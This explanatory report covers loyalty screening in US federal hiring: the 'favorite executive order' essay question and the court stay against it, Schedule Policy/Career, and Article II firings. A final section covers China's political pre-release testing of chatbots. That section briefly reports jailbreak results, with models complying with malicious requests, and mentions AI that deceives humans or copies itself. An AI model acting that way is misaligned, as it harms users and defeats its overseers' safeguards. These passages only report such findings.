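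The Office of Special Counsel, however, concluded that the June guidance had resolved PEER's concerns and that it could not find a prohibited practice. It reached that view early, from the text of the guidance, so its finding is weak evidence of how agencies later behaved. PEER replied that many agencies would not accept an application without completed essays. Heckman reports in *Despite OPM claims, federal job applicants can't skip 'loyalty question,' unions say* that the unions made the same point in court.

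This evidence doesn't show how often an answer changed a decision. The 2008 investigators determined that for the Justice Department by comparing rejection rates among similar candidates. Someone with access to the essays could do the same here by grouping the candidates managers recommended by what they wrote, then comparing how often leaders approved each group. Without such a comparison, there is good evidence that political appointees could use the answers, but not that they did so regularly.

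### The government's defence

The government gave three main reasons why the question was lawful. It said that answering was optional, and an OPM trainer told agencies that they had to ask the question but that applicants could decline to answer. It also pointed to the June guidance, which forbade any "ideological litmus test" and reminded managers of the merit principles. An OPM spokeswoman told Bloomberg Law that the questions had never been meant as a litmus test (*Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*).

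The more substantial argument was that the questions were relevant. An OPM official quoted in Axios' *Critics warn of loyalty test in new White House hiring guidelines* (2025) said that the President supervises the executive branch and has clear statutory authority to ask them. Agency staff must act consistently with the President's lawful orders, so on this view it is reasonable to ask candidates for examples of orders they are excited about.

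This is a version of the case for responsiveness, and much of it is right. A government may ask applicants whether they are willing to carry out its lawful policies. A policy analyst who has never looked at the department's current programme is probably a poor candidate under any president. Private employers commonly ask applicants what attracts them to the organisation's goals.

But willingness to carry out a policy is different from enthusiasm for it. Sir Robert Armstrong expected British civil servants to work just as hard on policies they opposed. An applicant like that might truthfully say that none of the President's orders was especially significant to him, and the question would make him look worse than someone who cared about one order and planned to stall the rest. A more direct test would ask applicants about a time they carried out a decision they disagreed with. The relevance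 argument is also very weak for a crane operator, whose work hardly changes with the President's priorities.

### How an optional question can sort applicants

Suppose 100 equally qualified people are interested in a set of federal jobs, and half support the President's programme while half oppose it. Ten of the opponents decide not to apply because of the essay question. Most of the supporters who apply write an enthusiastic answer, and most of the opponents who apply leave it blank. No one is disqualified for a blank answer, and no one scores the essays.

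| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in the jobs | 50 | 50 |
| Apply | 50 | 40 |
| Write an enthusiastic answer | 40 | 10 |
| Leave the answer blank | 10 | 30 |
| Hired if leaders ignore the answers and approve half of all applicants | 25 | 20 |
| Hired if leaders approve 60% of enthusiastic applicants and 40% of the others | 28 | 18 |

Even if the leaders ignore every answer, they hire more supporters, because some opponents never applied. If they also lean slightly towards enthusiastic applicants, a supporter interested in the jobs has a 56 percent chance of getting one, and an interested opponent has a 36 percent chance. A leader could produce this result without breaking any explicit rule in the guidance. They might not even notice the pattern, because each decision would look like a close choice between two good candidates.

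The numbers are invented, but the unions' brief describes real people who behaved in these ways. The statistician from the Department of Education read all 198 executive orders Trump had issued by then. She chose one on charter schools and school choice because she thought she could write about parts of it in a way the administration would like, though she did not support the policy and it had nothing to do with the job. Another applicant, who worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs, also looked for an order they could partly praise. Two other employees saw jobs that interested them but did not apply. One of them, a military veteran, considered the question contrary to American principles.

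The unions chose these four people to support their case, so their reactions don't show how common such reactions were. They do show a flaw in the question as a test of loyalty. In the example, opponents who pretend to be enthusiastic do as well as sincere supporters, and supporters who leave the space blank do worse than both. An administration worried about hidden obstruction would therefore reward applicants who hid their views well.

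### *Elrod*, *Branti* and *Rutan*

The unions relied mainly on three Supreme Court decisions about patronage. The earliest, *Elrod v. Burns*, had allowed political dismissals only in policymaking jobs.

*Branti v. Finkel* (1980) refined the exception. A newly appointed Democratic public defender in Rockland County, New York, wanted to replace two Republican assistants, who defended people who could not afford a lawyer. The Court ruled for the assistants. It said the government had to show that party affiliation was "an appropriate requirement for the effective performance" of the particular job, whether or not the job was labeled "policymaker." A lawyer's duty to a client is the same whatever the lawyer's party, while a governor's speechwriter may need to share the governor's beliefs.

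*Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) is the closest case to the Merit Hiring Plan because it covered people who had never held the job. In 1980 Governor James Thompson froze state hiring and barred agencies from filling posts without his office's permission. According to the allegations described by the U.S. Supreme Court, agencies first screened applicants under the ordinary civil service rules, then sent their choices to the Governor's Office, which favoured people with Republican support. One plaintiff said he could not get work as a prison guard because local Republican officials would not back him. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a government may not make hiring, promotion, transfer or recall after a layoff depend on political belief or association unless it has a vital interest in doing so. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that patronage was as old as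 American party politics and so could not be unconstitutional.

Agencies under the 2025 plan likewise selected candidates by merit and then sent them to political appointees for approval. But the federal essay did not ask about party, whereas Illinois allegedly looked for actual party support. In response, the unions cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), which protects employees from punishment for political views that a supervisor mistakenly thinks they hold. On that reasoning, it could be unlawful to reject an applicant because a blank answer looked like opposition.

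A claim under the patronage decisions also required showing that the job depended on a political condition. In *Rutan* the Court assumed that the allegations were true because the state had moved to dismiss the case before trial. The federal government denied that the answers affected hiring, so the unions needed arguments that did not depend on proving that anyone had lost a job over an essay.

### The unions' other claims

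The First Amendment protects people from having to express political views or being punished for them. The unions argued that the question compelled speech, because applicants who wanted the job felt they had to write something favourable. They said it also chilled speech, because others kept quiet or did not apply, and invited officials to discriminate by viewpoint. The compelled and chilled speech arguments depend heavily on whether applicants could really leave the question blank, not on what officials eventually did with the answers, which is why the dispute over online forms mattered.

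The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful or that the agency has not reasonably explained. In their brief, the American Federation of Government Employees and two other unions based their claim under the Act partly on OPM's failure to explain how leaders should use the answers.

The unions claimed that the government was violating the Privacy Act by collecting irrelevant information about applicants' protected political activity, according to Protect Democracy's *"Loyalty hiring" is politicizing the civil service* (2025). Rejected Honors Program applicants had brought claims under the same law over McDonald's internet searches. The unions' claim may be harder to argue, because the act allows such a record when the person expressly authorises it, and applicants wrote these essays themselves. The unions could reply that an answer given for fear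 of losing a job is hardly voluntary. They did not rely on the Privacy Act when they asked the court to halt the question during the lawsuit.

### Judge O'Toole's stay of September 11, 2026

The unions sued in Boston on November 6, 2025, and asked for a stay and a preliminary injunction two weeks later. Judge George O'Toole, a Clinton appointee, heard arguments on March 11, 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*). OPM updated its guidance on the essays on April 30 (OPM, *Merit Hiring Plan Resources*), but the question remained in use. O'Toole granted a stay on September 11, almost ten months after the unions had asked for one. In that time, the number of postings that included the question grew more than tenfold.

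Judge O'Toole found that the unions' members had reasonably understood the question as an attempt to discover their political views. He noted that the jobs ranged from air traffic control specialist to crane operator to nuclear materials courier, and that the Civil Service Reform Act bars employment decisions based on political affiliation for such jobs. The unions were therefore likely to show that there was "no legitimate governmental interest in inquiring into the political beliefs of applicants" for civil service vacancies (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*). He concluded that the question probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act by infringing on First Amendment rights.

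On this reasoning, asking the question is itself the problem, so the unions did not have to prove that officials had rejected anyone for a bad answer. That makes the ruling more useful to applicants than *Rutan*, since a rejected candidate almost never learns what a political appointee thought of an essay. But the ruling depends on reading the question as one about belief. The government's best response is that it asked about implementing lawful policy, which *Branti* might permit for some jobs. That response is hard to defend because the question included the words "significant to you" and the government used it for nearly every occupation.

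O'Toole's finding is preliminary. He decided that the unions were likely to win and that their members would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Santizo (2026), writing for the unions' side in *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants*, says the order prevents OPM from enforcing its directive to include the question while the case continues.

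The unions had wanted a broader order. Protect Democracy's proposed order (2025) would have suspended the use of the question in hiring as well as its inclusion on forms. Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* that O'Toole found he could not prevent officials from considering answers that applicants had already given. This is probably because he issued a stay under the Administrative Procedure Act, which suspends an agency's action, in this case OPM's instructions. A stay does not remove essays from files that other agencies already hold, or directly control what their managers consider when choosing between candidates. People who had applied before September 11 therefore got little from the ruling, and the statistician's essay on school choice could still count for or against her.

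The government had 60 days to appeal the stay. By September 25, OPM had replaced the question. Wagner (2026) writes in *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* that the new question asks less about applicants' personal politics and more about their ability to follow instructions. A successful appeal would therefore matter mainly if the administration wanted to restore the old wording.

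The change is an improvement because the passing answers no longer need to change after an election. But a question about following instructions only partly tests fidelity to law unless it also covers refusing unlawful ones. Political appointees still review the candidates whom managers recommend, and they can search the internet for a candidate's politics as easily as McDonald did in 2006. New employees in posts that the administration moves into Schedule Policy/Career will also lack the usual protection against dismissal, so they may still face pressure to agree after they are hired.

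## Schedule Policy/Career and the loss of appeal rights

President Trump moved the first federal jobs into Schedule Policy/Career on June 3, 2026. The people who hold them remain career employees, but agencies can now dismiss them "at will", without the usual procedures or an appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Officials who can be dismissed at any time, without outside review, have a strong reason to work out what their managers want to hear, so critics expect the change to enforce allegiance even if nobody is asked about it. The administration's own rules forbid loyalty tests in these jobs. Much of the dispute is about how much that ban protects employees when the agency that dismisses someone also judges the complaint.

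### From Schedule F to the order of June 2026

Earlier administrations had applied the 1978 law's exemption for policy posts only to political appointees. In October 2020 President Trump created Schedule F, which extended the exemption to career jobs that do not normally change hands when a new president takes office. No agency had moved any jobs into Schedule F before Trump left office, and President Biden abolished it in January 2021.

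Biden's OPM then tried to make a revival harder. OPM's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024) limited the definition of exempt policy posts to political appointments. It created procedures for involuntary moves, with a right of appeal to the MSPB, and let employees who were moved keep their existing protection. OPM admitted at the time that it could not stop a president from creating a new schedule.

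Trump revived the schedule under its new name, Schedule Policy/Career, on January 20, 2025. He was able to suspend the definition and the procedures immediately because OPM had issued them under authority delegated by the President. But OPM had used a power given to it directly by Congress to guarantee that moved employees would keep their protection, so removing that guarantee required a new regulation. OPM published that regulation, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, in February 2026. About 94 percent of the 40,500 public comments opposed it, though that is a poor measure of public opinion, since one commenter's submission counted as 3,200 comments.

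Trump moved employees into Schedule Policy/Career in June with an order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, and a 229-page list of jobs; the regulation itself had not moved anyone. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that about 8,000 employees held them and that 97 percent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main pay scale. OPM had earlier estimated that the rule could affect 50,000 people, about 2 percent of the federal workforce.

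Most of the job titles are managerial, and many concern budgets, purchasing or personnel. The list also includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose influence on policy is not obvious from their titles. Coverage varies widely by agency. The Office of Management and Budget, with 518 employees, had 137 positions on the list, while the Department of Agriculture, with more than 74,000, had 81.

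Bednar, a law professor who opposes the schedule, suspects that the administration started with senior supervisors because their reclassification is the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add other employees if it wins. This is speculation, but the rule would allow such an expansion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026), the rule sets no limit on the number of jobs, gives employees no appeal against reclassification, and lets agency heads rewrite a job's duties so that it qualifies for the schedule.

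### What a moved employee loses

The table compares a career employee who has completed any trial period with an employee in the new schedule. It draws on the Congressional Research Service and on OPM's model policies.

| | Protected career employee | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for dismissal | Unacceptable performance, or a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service" | Any reason consistent with the agency's mission, unless a law or policy forbids it |
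| Before dismissal | Right to notice and a chance to respond | No right to either |
| Poor performance | Statutory removal procedure | No improvement plan or gradual discipline required |
| Appeal against dismissal | MSPB, then a federal appeals court | None |
| Complaint of political discrimination or whistleblower retaliation | Office of Special Counsel | The agency's own lawyers |

An agency has to write very little to dismiss someone. OPM's *Sample Termination Notice to Schedule Policy/Career Employee* (2026) has a space for naming poor performance or misconduct if either is the reason, but no space for any other reason. In later answers to agencies, OPM said they could also dismiss people for "mission-based" reasons, such as losing a security clearance or refusing a transfer to another part of the country. It said agencies should contact OPM before dismissing anyone and should usually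 give advance notice. This advice may prevent some hasty dismissals, but it doesn't restore the employee's right to notice.

The June order also directed agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for employees in the schedule. OPM had written that the government needed an "incentive architecture" to encourage staff to carry out the President's priorities accurately. The schedule gives agency leaders considerable power over pay and dismissal.

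### What the rule forbids and who enforces the ban

Under the February rule, employees and applicants "are not required to personally or politically support the current President" or the administration's policies. They must carry out those policies "to the best of their ability", consistent with their constitutional oath, and can be dismissed if they fail to. Sir Robert Armstrong asked much the same of British civil servants in 1985. As written, the standard could stay in place after a change of government, since a president of either party could apply it to the same employees.

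Hiring for Schedule Policy/Career jobs must remain competitive and based on merit. Agencies must also adopt policies against all the practices that the law prohibits for other staff, such as political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. Kupor (2026) told agencies in a memo, *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, that they also could not use the schedule to get around layoff rules.

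The ban is therefore broad as written, but the employee's own agency now enforces it. OPM's model policy, *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees*, gives an employee 15 business days to complain to the agency's general counsel, who in a large department is usually a political appointee. The general counsel picks an "unbiased" official from the same office to decide the case, and a written decision is due within 60 days of the complaint. The agency head or general counsel may reopen the decision, but the policy allows no further review.

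Agencies may design a different procedure, and OPM says it will review their actions for compliance. Employees can still report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Some may be able to file a grievance under an existing union contract, at least until the agency persuades the labor relations authority that their jobs fall outside the union's bargaining unit.

### Whether the ban can work without an outside appeal

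Suppose a budget analyst produces an honest estimate that embarrasses her agency's leaders, and they dismiss her for "unacceptable performance". If she could appeal to the MSPB, the agency would have to support that charge with evidence. She could win by showing that her work was good, without having to prove the leaders' real motive.

Under Schedule Policy/Career, a dismissed analyst cannot defend herself by showing that her work was good, because the agency does not need a good reason to dismiss her. She has to show that its reason was forbidden. She has about three weeks to file a detailed complaint, with no right to see the agency's files, and the people who judge it work for the leaders she accuses. An incompetent analyst would receive the same letter, so her colleagues cannot tell whether she was dismissed for poor work or for a forbidden reason. Some of them will probably soften their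 next estimate, much as federal employees grew more cautious under Truman's loyalty boards.

OPM calls fears of political firings speculative. It argues that the President has a strong motive to enforce the ban on them himself, because replacing experienced staff with loyal amateurs would make it harder to carry out his programme. This is a good reason to doubt that there will be a mass purge. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an official would dismiss a single analyst for producing unwelcome figures, since the official would benefit immediately and the President may never hear about it.

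OPM also argues that for the first six decades of the merit system, employees could not appeal a dismissal to anyone outside their agency. The reformers of 1883 saw little danger in this, because a politician gains little by firing a clerk if he cannot give the job to a supporter. That reasoning depends on nonpartisan hiring, and in 2025 the administration gave political appointees a larger role in approving candidates for career jobs. The reasoning also assumes that political dismissals are meant to create vacancies. In the analyst's case, the purpose is to stop her from producing estimates, and it does not matter who replaces her.

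OPM's best evidence comes from the states, more than 20 of which have made some or all of their employees at-will. OPM found no sign that patronage had returned there. In a survey of Mississippi personnel directors, 86 percent agreed that at-will dismissals were for good cause and 5 percent disagreed, but personnel directors help run the system they were rating. OPM gave less weight to a survey of one state's reforms that found employees dissatisfied, arguing that employees focus on their own benefits. It also took its opponents' failure to document harm in the states as a sign that there was little harm, but if nobody independent investigates dismissals, there will be little documentation either way.

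An employee might still sue in the ordinary courts. John Service won in 1957 because the State Department had broken its own regulations, and the ban on loyalty tests is now a regulation. But in *United States v. Fausto* (1988) the Supreme Court held that employees whom the 1978 law excludes from its appeals system cannot challenge their dismissal in a district court. OPM denied reading *Fausto* to cover constitutional claims, so a First Amendment claim under *Elrod* and *Branti* may survive. The government would probably answer that these jobs fall under the exception for policymakers.

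The outside appeal that these employees lost was unreliable. The MSPB had too few members to decide cases for all of Trump's first term and about eight months of his second, and a full appeal can take years. Still, a manager who may have to justify a dismissal to outsiders has a reason to keep honest records. That reason matters most when the employee advises on policy, and the new schedule removes it for those dismissals.

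### The evidence that agencies struggle to remove staff

The administration relies heavily on surveys by the MSPB. Only 41 percent of supervisors were confident they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and 26 percent were confident they could do so for poor performance. The Department of Health and Human Services told OPM that in three successive years it had dismissed five, four and seven tenured employees, out of about 90,000, for poor performance. In a separate survey, 30 percent of the department's staff said poor performers in their unit usually stayed and continued to underperform.

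Critics replied that the surveys measure perceptions rather than performance. More than 83 percent of federal employees said their colleagues produced high-quality work always or most of the time. Some commenters blamed weak support from senior managers and understaffed personnel offices, and recommended better training. They also noted that an average MSPB case took only 130 days in 2024. OPM answered that this figure covered only the first stage, and that decades of advice about training had achieved little.

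OPM has the stronger argument here. The health department's figures leave out people who resigned under pressure, but the true number of poor performers among 90,000 employees is surely much higher than seven. But the evidence is mostly about the workforce in general, while the order covers a small group of senior staff. The evidence also supports a faster removal procedure much more than it supports letting agencies judge complaints against themselves. Congress could address most of the problem that supervisors describe by shortening MSPB appeals or limiting them to claims that a dismissal was political or retaliatory.

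### The evidence of "policy resistance"

The other justification is that career staff obstruct policies they dislike. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) quotes Kupor's view that disagreement becomes unacceptable when employees try to "actively thwart or undermine" the administration's priorities. That is a reasonable line, and he referred specifically to lawful orders. How often employees cross it is harder to establish.

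OPM's most specific example comes from the Department of Education, which reported that career employees in Trump's first term would not constructively help draft important regulations, including those on sex discrimination in schools, so political appointees had to write most of them. OPM also cited a study of the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan, in which career staff moved enforcement in the opposite direction from the administration's goals. OPM's other examples include leaks of draft rules and US African Development Foundation staff who refused to let a White House cost-cutting team into their building.

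Commenters objected that many of the examples were statements about what someone might do, not things anyone had done. One "useful tools" guide to subverting orders came from a man who had already retired. Commenters also pointed out that the agency in the environmental study had no Senate-confirmed head when its staff departed from Reagan's policy. OPM replied that the agency had an acting head and that the staff must have known what the administration wanted. Commenters cited research finding that career officials generally follow the president's agenda. OPM agreed that most do, but said that a significant minority do not.

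Soon after Trump's return, an administrative judge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission emailed the whole agency to say that she would not take part in targeting people "through the recent illegal executive orders". OPM treated this as defiance based on her personal views and said that line employees may not decide for themselves whether a policy is constitutional. Her defenders said she was refusing orders that she believed to be unlawful. She was announcing a breach of duty if the orders were lawful, but even the new schedule's policies would protect her refusal if they required her to break the law. Much can therefore depend on who classifies a refusal as resistance, and if an employee in the schedule refused an order, the agency that gave it would decide.

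One commenter observed that OPM had cited no case in which an agency confronted real obstruction and found its existing powers inadequate. OPM answered that widespread resistance itself proved those powers inadequate. That does not follow, because agencies may not have used the powers they had. The Education Department's account is good evidence that obstruction happens, although it comes from an agency whose current leaders favour the schedule. Neither that account nor the other examples show how common obstruction is, or that an appeal right protected the people responsible. OPM added that it would defer to the President's judgment even if the evidence had not convinced it.

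### The lawsuits and the first months

PEER, the American Federation of Government Employees, the National Treasury Employees Union and the whistleblower organisation Government Accountability Project have sued over the schedule. They argue that Congress meant the exemption for policy posts to cover only political appointees. OPM replies that, even if they are right, the President may turn career posts into political ones and then choose to treat them as career posts. Opponents also argue that job protection is a kind of property, which the government cannot take without notice and a hearing.

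Another argument against the rule is that OPM did not justify it as the Administrative Procedure Act requires. This argument may be hard to use against the transfers themselves. Under Schedule F, OPM would have moved the jobs, but under Schedule Policy/Career the President moves them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have not treated the President as an "agency" under that act.

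Most of the litigation was on hold until Trump moved positions into the schedule, and by early June 2026 the courts had not ruled on the main arguments. Bednar thinks the challengers have serious claims but will face more hostility at the Supreme Court than in the lower courts. He suggested watching for immediate, unexplained dismissals. None seems to have attracted wide attention so far, but a single dismissal could easily go unnoticed. The effect on what employees are willing to write or say also does not depend on many people losing their jobs.

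### The claim that Article II overrides job protection

Schedule Policy/Career relies on an exemption in a statute. The administration has also dismissed people who still had full statutory protection, on the theory that the Constitution overrides that protection. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the President, and the government argues that Congress therefore cannot restrict the dismissal of some officials who exercise that power for him. If that is correct, the President can dismiss those officials without reclassifying them first.

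Maurene Comey's case tested the theory. She had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years and was rated "outstanding" in every annual review from 2019 to 2024 (Bednar, *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?*, 2026). In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing only Article II and "the laws of the United States". She sued, alleging that she was fired for her perceived politics or because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and a prominent critic of Trump.

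The government argued that a statute makes federal prosecutors "subject to removal by the Attorney General". It also argued that any limits the civil service law placed on that power were unconstitutional, because prosecutors exercise powers that belong to the President alone. Furman (2026) rejected both arguments in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* on October 26, 2026. He held that the Attorney General may remove a prosecutor, but only for the reasons and by the procedures in the civil service law, which the department had plainly violated. He relied on nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent that lets Congress restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who rank below the heads of departments. The government said that recent Supreme Court decisions had undermined this precedent, but Furman answered that a lower court could not make that judgment and that the argument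 was wrong in any case.

He awarded Comey back pay and retroactive reinstatement up to December 20, 2025, around when she apparently accepted another job. He declared violations of the separation of powers, the statutes and due process, so she did not have to prove that the department had dismissed her for political reasons. The budget analyst in the new schedule would have to prove a political motive. Bloomberg Government reports that, according to the February rule, a minority of federal attorneys, those with policy-related roles, are expected to move into the schedule.

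The Justice Department plans to appeal Judge Furman's ruling, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026). Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, argues that this ruling and the one in *Comans* matter for other career employees who received similar letters. Chuzi represents dismissed employees, and a district court's decision does not bind other judges.

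A ruling from the Federal Circuit would affect many more people, because that court reviews the MSPB's decisions. In June 2026 its full bench agreed to hear a challenge to the Article II dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Appeals courts normally use three-judge panels and reserve full-court review for their most important cases. A defeat for the administration would restrict dismissals by letter but leave Schedule Policy/Career in place, because the schedule does not depend on the constitutional claim. Other challenges are continuing. In early December a judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's case to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

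## China's political tests for language models

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first show the government that the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable. The company tests the model against a list of 31 risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), then runs its own tests. This is the clearest case so far of a state examining the political values of AI systems before release. It is not quite loyalty screening, because the result decides whether a product can launch rather than who gets a public job or contract.

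### The duty to uphold "core socialist values"

China's main rules on generative AI, known as the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) quote the central provision, Article 4, in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, a study of Chinese models and Japanese models derived from them. It requires providers and users to "adhere to the socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans generating content that incites subversion, damages the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability, along with content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. The rules cover every generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, including those of foreign companies.

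Companies must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, a company submits its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, and its rules for the workers who label training data. It also submits a report on its own tests, signed by its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance. The authorities also test the model themselves before release, and can fail it even if it passed all the company's tests.

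Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* reports that the CAC had approved about 40 models and applications by early 2024. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. These totals don't show how many companies failed or gave up.

### The risks, the question banks and the pass marks

The detailed requirements come from TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main numerical requirements. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company helped draft both documents,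 and DeepSeek helped draft the second. Bit Wise describes the national standard as a recommendation that has no legal force but could become binding in practice, because companies use it to prepare their filings.

Both documents divide the 31 risks into five categories.

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
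| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The standard turns "core socialist values" into a list of things a model must not produce, and does not test whether the model holds any of the twelve values.

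Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update at least weekly and use to filter training data, users' questions and the model's answers. It has to cover only the first two categories, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies must also reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy".

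They then test the model with three banks of questions.

| Test | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the general test, both human graders and automated tools check the answers, and the model must reach 90 percent on each check.

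Suppose that human graders find 930 of a model's 1,000 general answers acceptable and the automated check finds 915, so the model passes both checks. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it must refuse, which passes because the minimum is 285. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it must answer, and the limit is 15, so it fails. The company then retrains it to be less cautious. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it must answer, but it also refuses only 283 of those it must refuse, so it fails that test.

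Without the must-answer questions, a company could pass the test with a model that refused everything. Such a model would score 100 percent on the must-refuse questions, and presumably on the general ones too, because a refusal contains no forbidden content. But it would be useless, and Chinese regulators want their companies to compete with American ones.

The must-answer bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics. Under the general test, its answers also must not harm the national image. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to repeat the official account. Applicants for US federal jobs, by contrast, could leave the essay on the President's policies blank, at least on paper.

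The pass marks are less strict on any single topic than they appear, because each test combines all its risks into one score. A must-refuse bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on subversion, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model could answer all 12, refuse the other 288, and pass with 96 percent. Officials are unlikely to accept that, so their own tests, whose questions and pass marks are not public, matter more than the published numbers.

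### Ordinary safety content and political content

Most of the 31 risks, such as those involving privacy, copyright, discrimination and bad medical advice, would be familiar to regulators in other countries. Only three of the eight risks in the category named after socialist values are plainly political: subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; and threats to national unity or social stability. In 2024, Fudan University and a government standards institute released a simulated set of 2,100 test questions, of which 300, or one in seven, cover these three risks.

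The requirements are stricter for political content than this share suggests. The keyword library and the must-refuse bank only have to cover socialist values and discrimination. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's bottom line. TC260-003 also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but included no test for these risks, and the draft of the national standard dropped the passage.

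The ordinary content seems to have had some benefit. Researchers outside China have found that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures and produce less violence and pornography, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. But the standard's question banks do not require companies to test whether users can trick a model into misbehaving. When US government testers used a common trick, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 percent.

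Chinese regulators justify the whole list on safety grounds. According to the introduction to the national standard, generative AI brings convenience but also many new risks, so a minimum level of safety is urgently needed. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion. President Xi Jinping has spoken of "unprecedented risks", and the government has added AI to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

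A chatbot can give the same false or dangerous answer to millions of people, so a government may reasonably want to check it first. That concern supports testing for bomb instructions or invented news of a bank collapse, but it supports suppressing an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square only if the aim is to protect the party's hold on power. The phrase "harming the national image" covers true criticism as well as lies.

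The change-of-government question is of little use in a one-party state, so for China it is better to ask whether the passing answers change when the leadership's line changes but the law does not. They probably do. Companies must update their test questions every month, which Bit Wise explains as a way to keep up with changing censorship directives. Some updates will have innocent reasons, such as new slang for drugs. But if a senior official falls from favour, an answer praising him could become unacceptable within a week without any change in the law.

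### Officials in the conference room, 2024

The best account of the official tests is a July 2024 Financial Times report based on interviews with people who took part. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes much of it. The CAC made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others submit their models for review. Officials asked each model a long list of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi.

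An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team audited its model in the office conference room. The model failed the first time, and "the reason wasn't very clear". The company asked its competitors for advice, adjusted the model by guesswork, and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

This company knew even less about its failure than Dorothy Bailey had known about hers, though it could try again. TC260-003 lets a company argue in its own report that an unusual safety measure works as well as the prescribed one, but it has no procedure for contesting an official test result. A company that doesn't know which answers failed has good reason to censor more than the rules require, and only the limit on refusals discourages this.

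Provincial CAC offices often asked for more than the published pass marks. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions rather than 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. However, Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who thought companies could use forbidden training data and conceal it.

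Companies also added filters outside the model. Lider (2024) describes how 01.AI's chatbot displayed an answer, then replaced it with an apology. Huan Li, a chatbot developer, explained that programmers find it hard to control what a model writes, so they add a second program, similar to a spam filter, that replaces sensitive answers as they appear. As a result, a model that people download and run themselves may answer more freely than the same company's chatbot.

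### The position in 2025 and 2026

The national standard made the system more settled. In 2024 almost every company ran its own tests. By late 2025 specialised agencies were helping companies pass, according to a summary in Ben's Bites of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The summary's phrase "2,000-question ideological test" is a little misleading, because 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank for all 31 risks, including copyright and privacy.

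Chinese authorities continue to enforce the rules after a model launches. In 2025 they announced that they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. In April 2026 the CAC announced an investigation into AI applications, and on 6 July it published the first results, which involved Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and two other companies (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The CAC also proposed in December 2025 that humanlike AI, such as companion chatbots, should espouse core socialist values and undergo security reviews (Scientific American).

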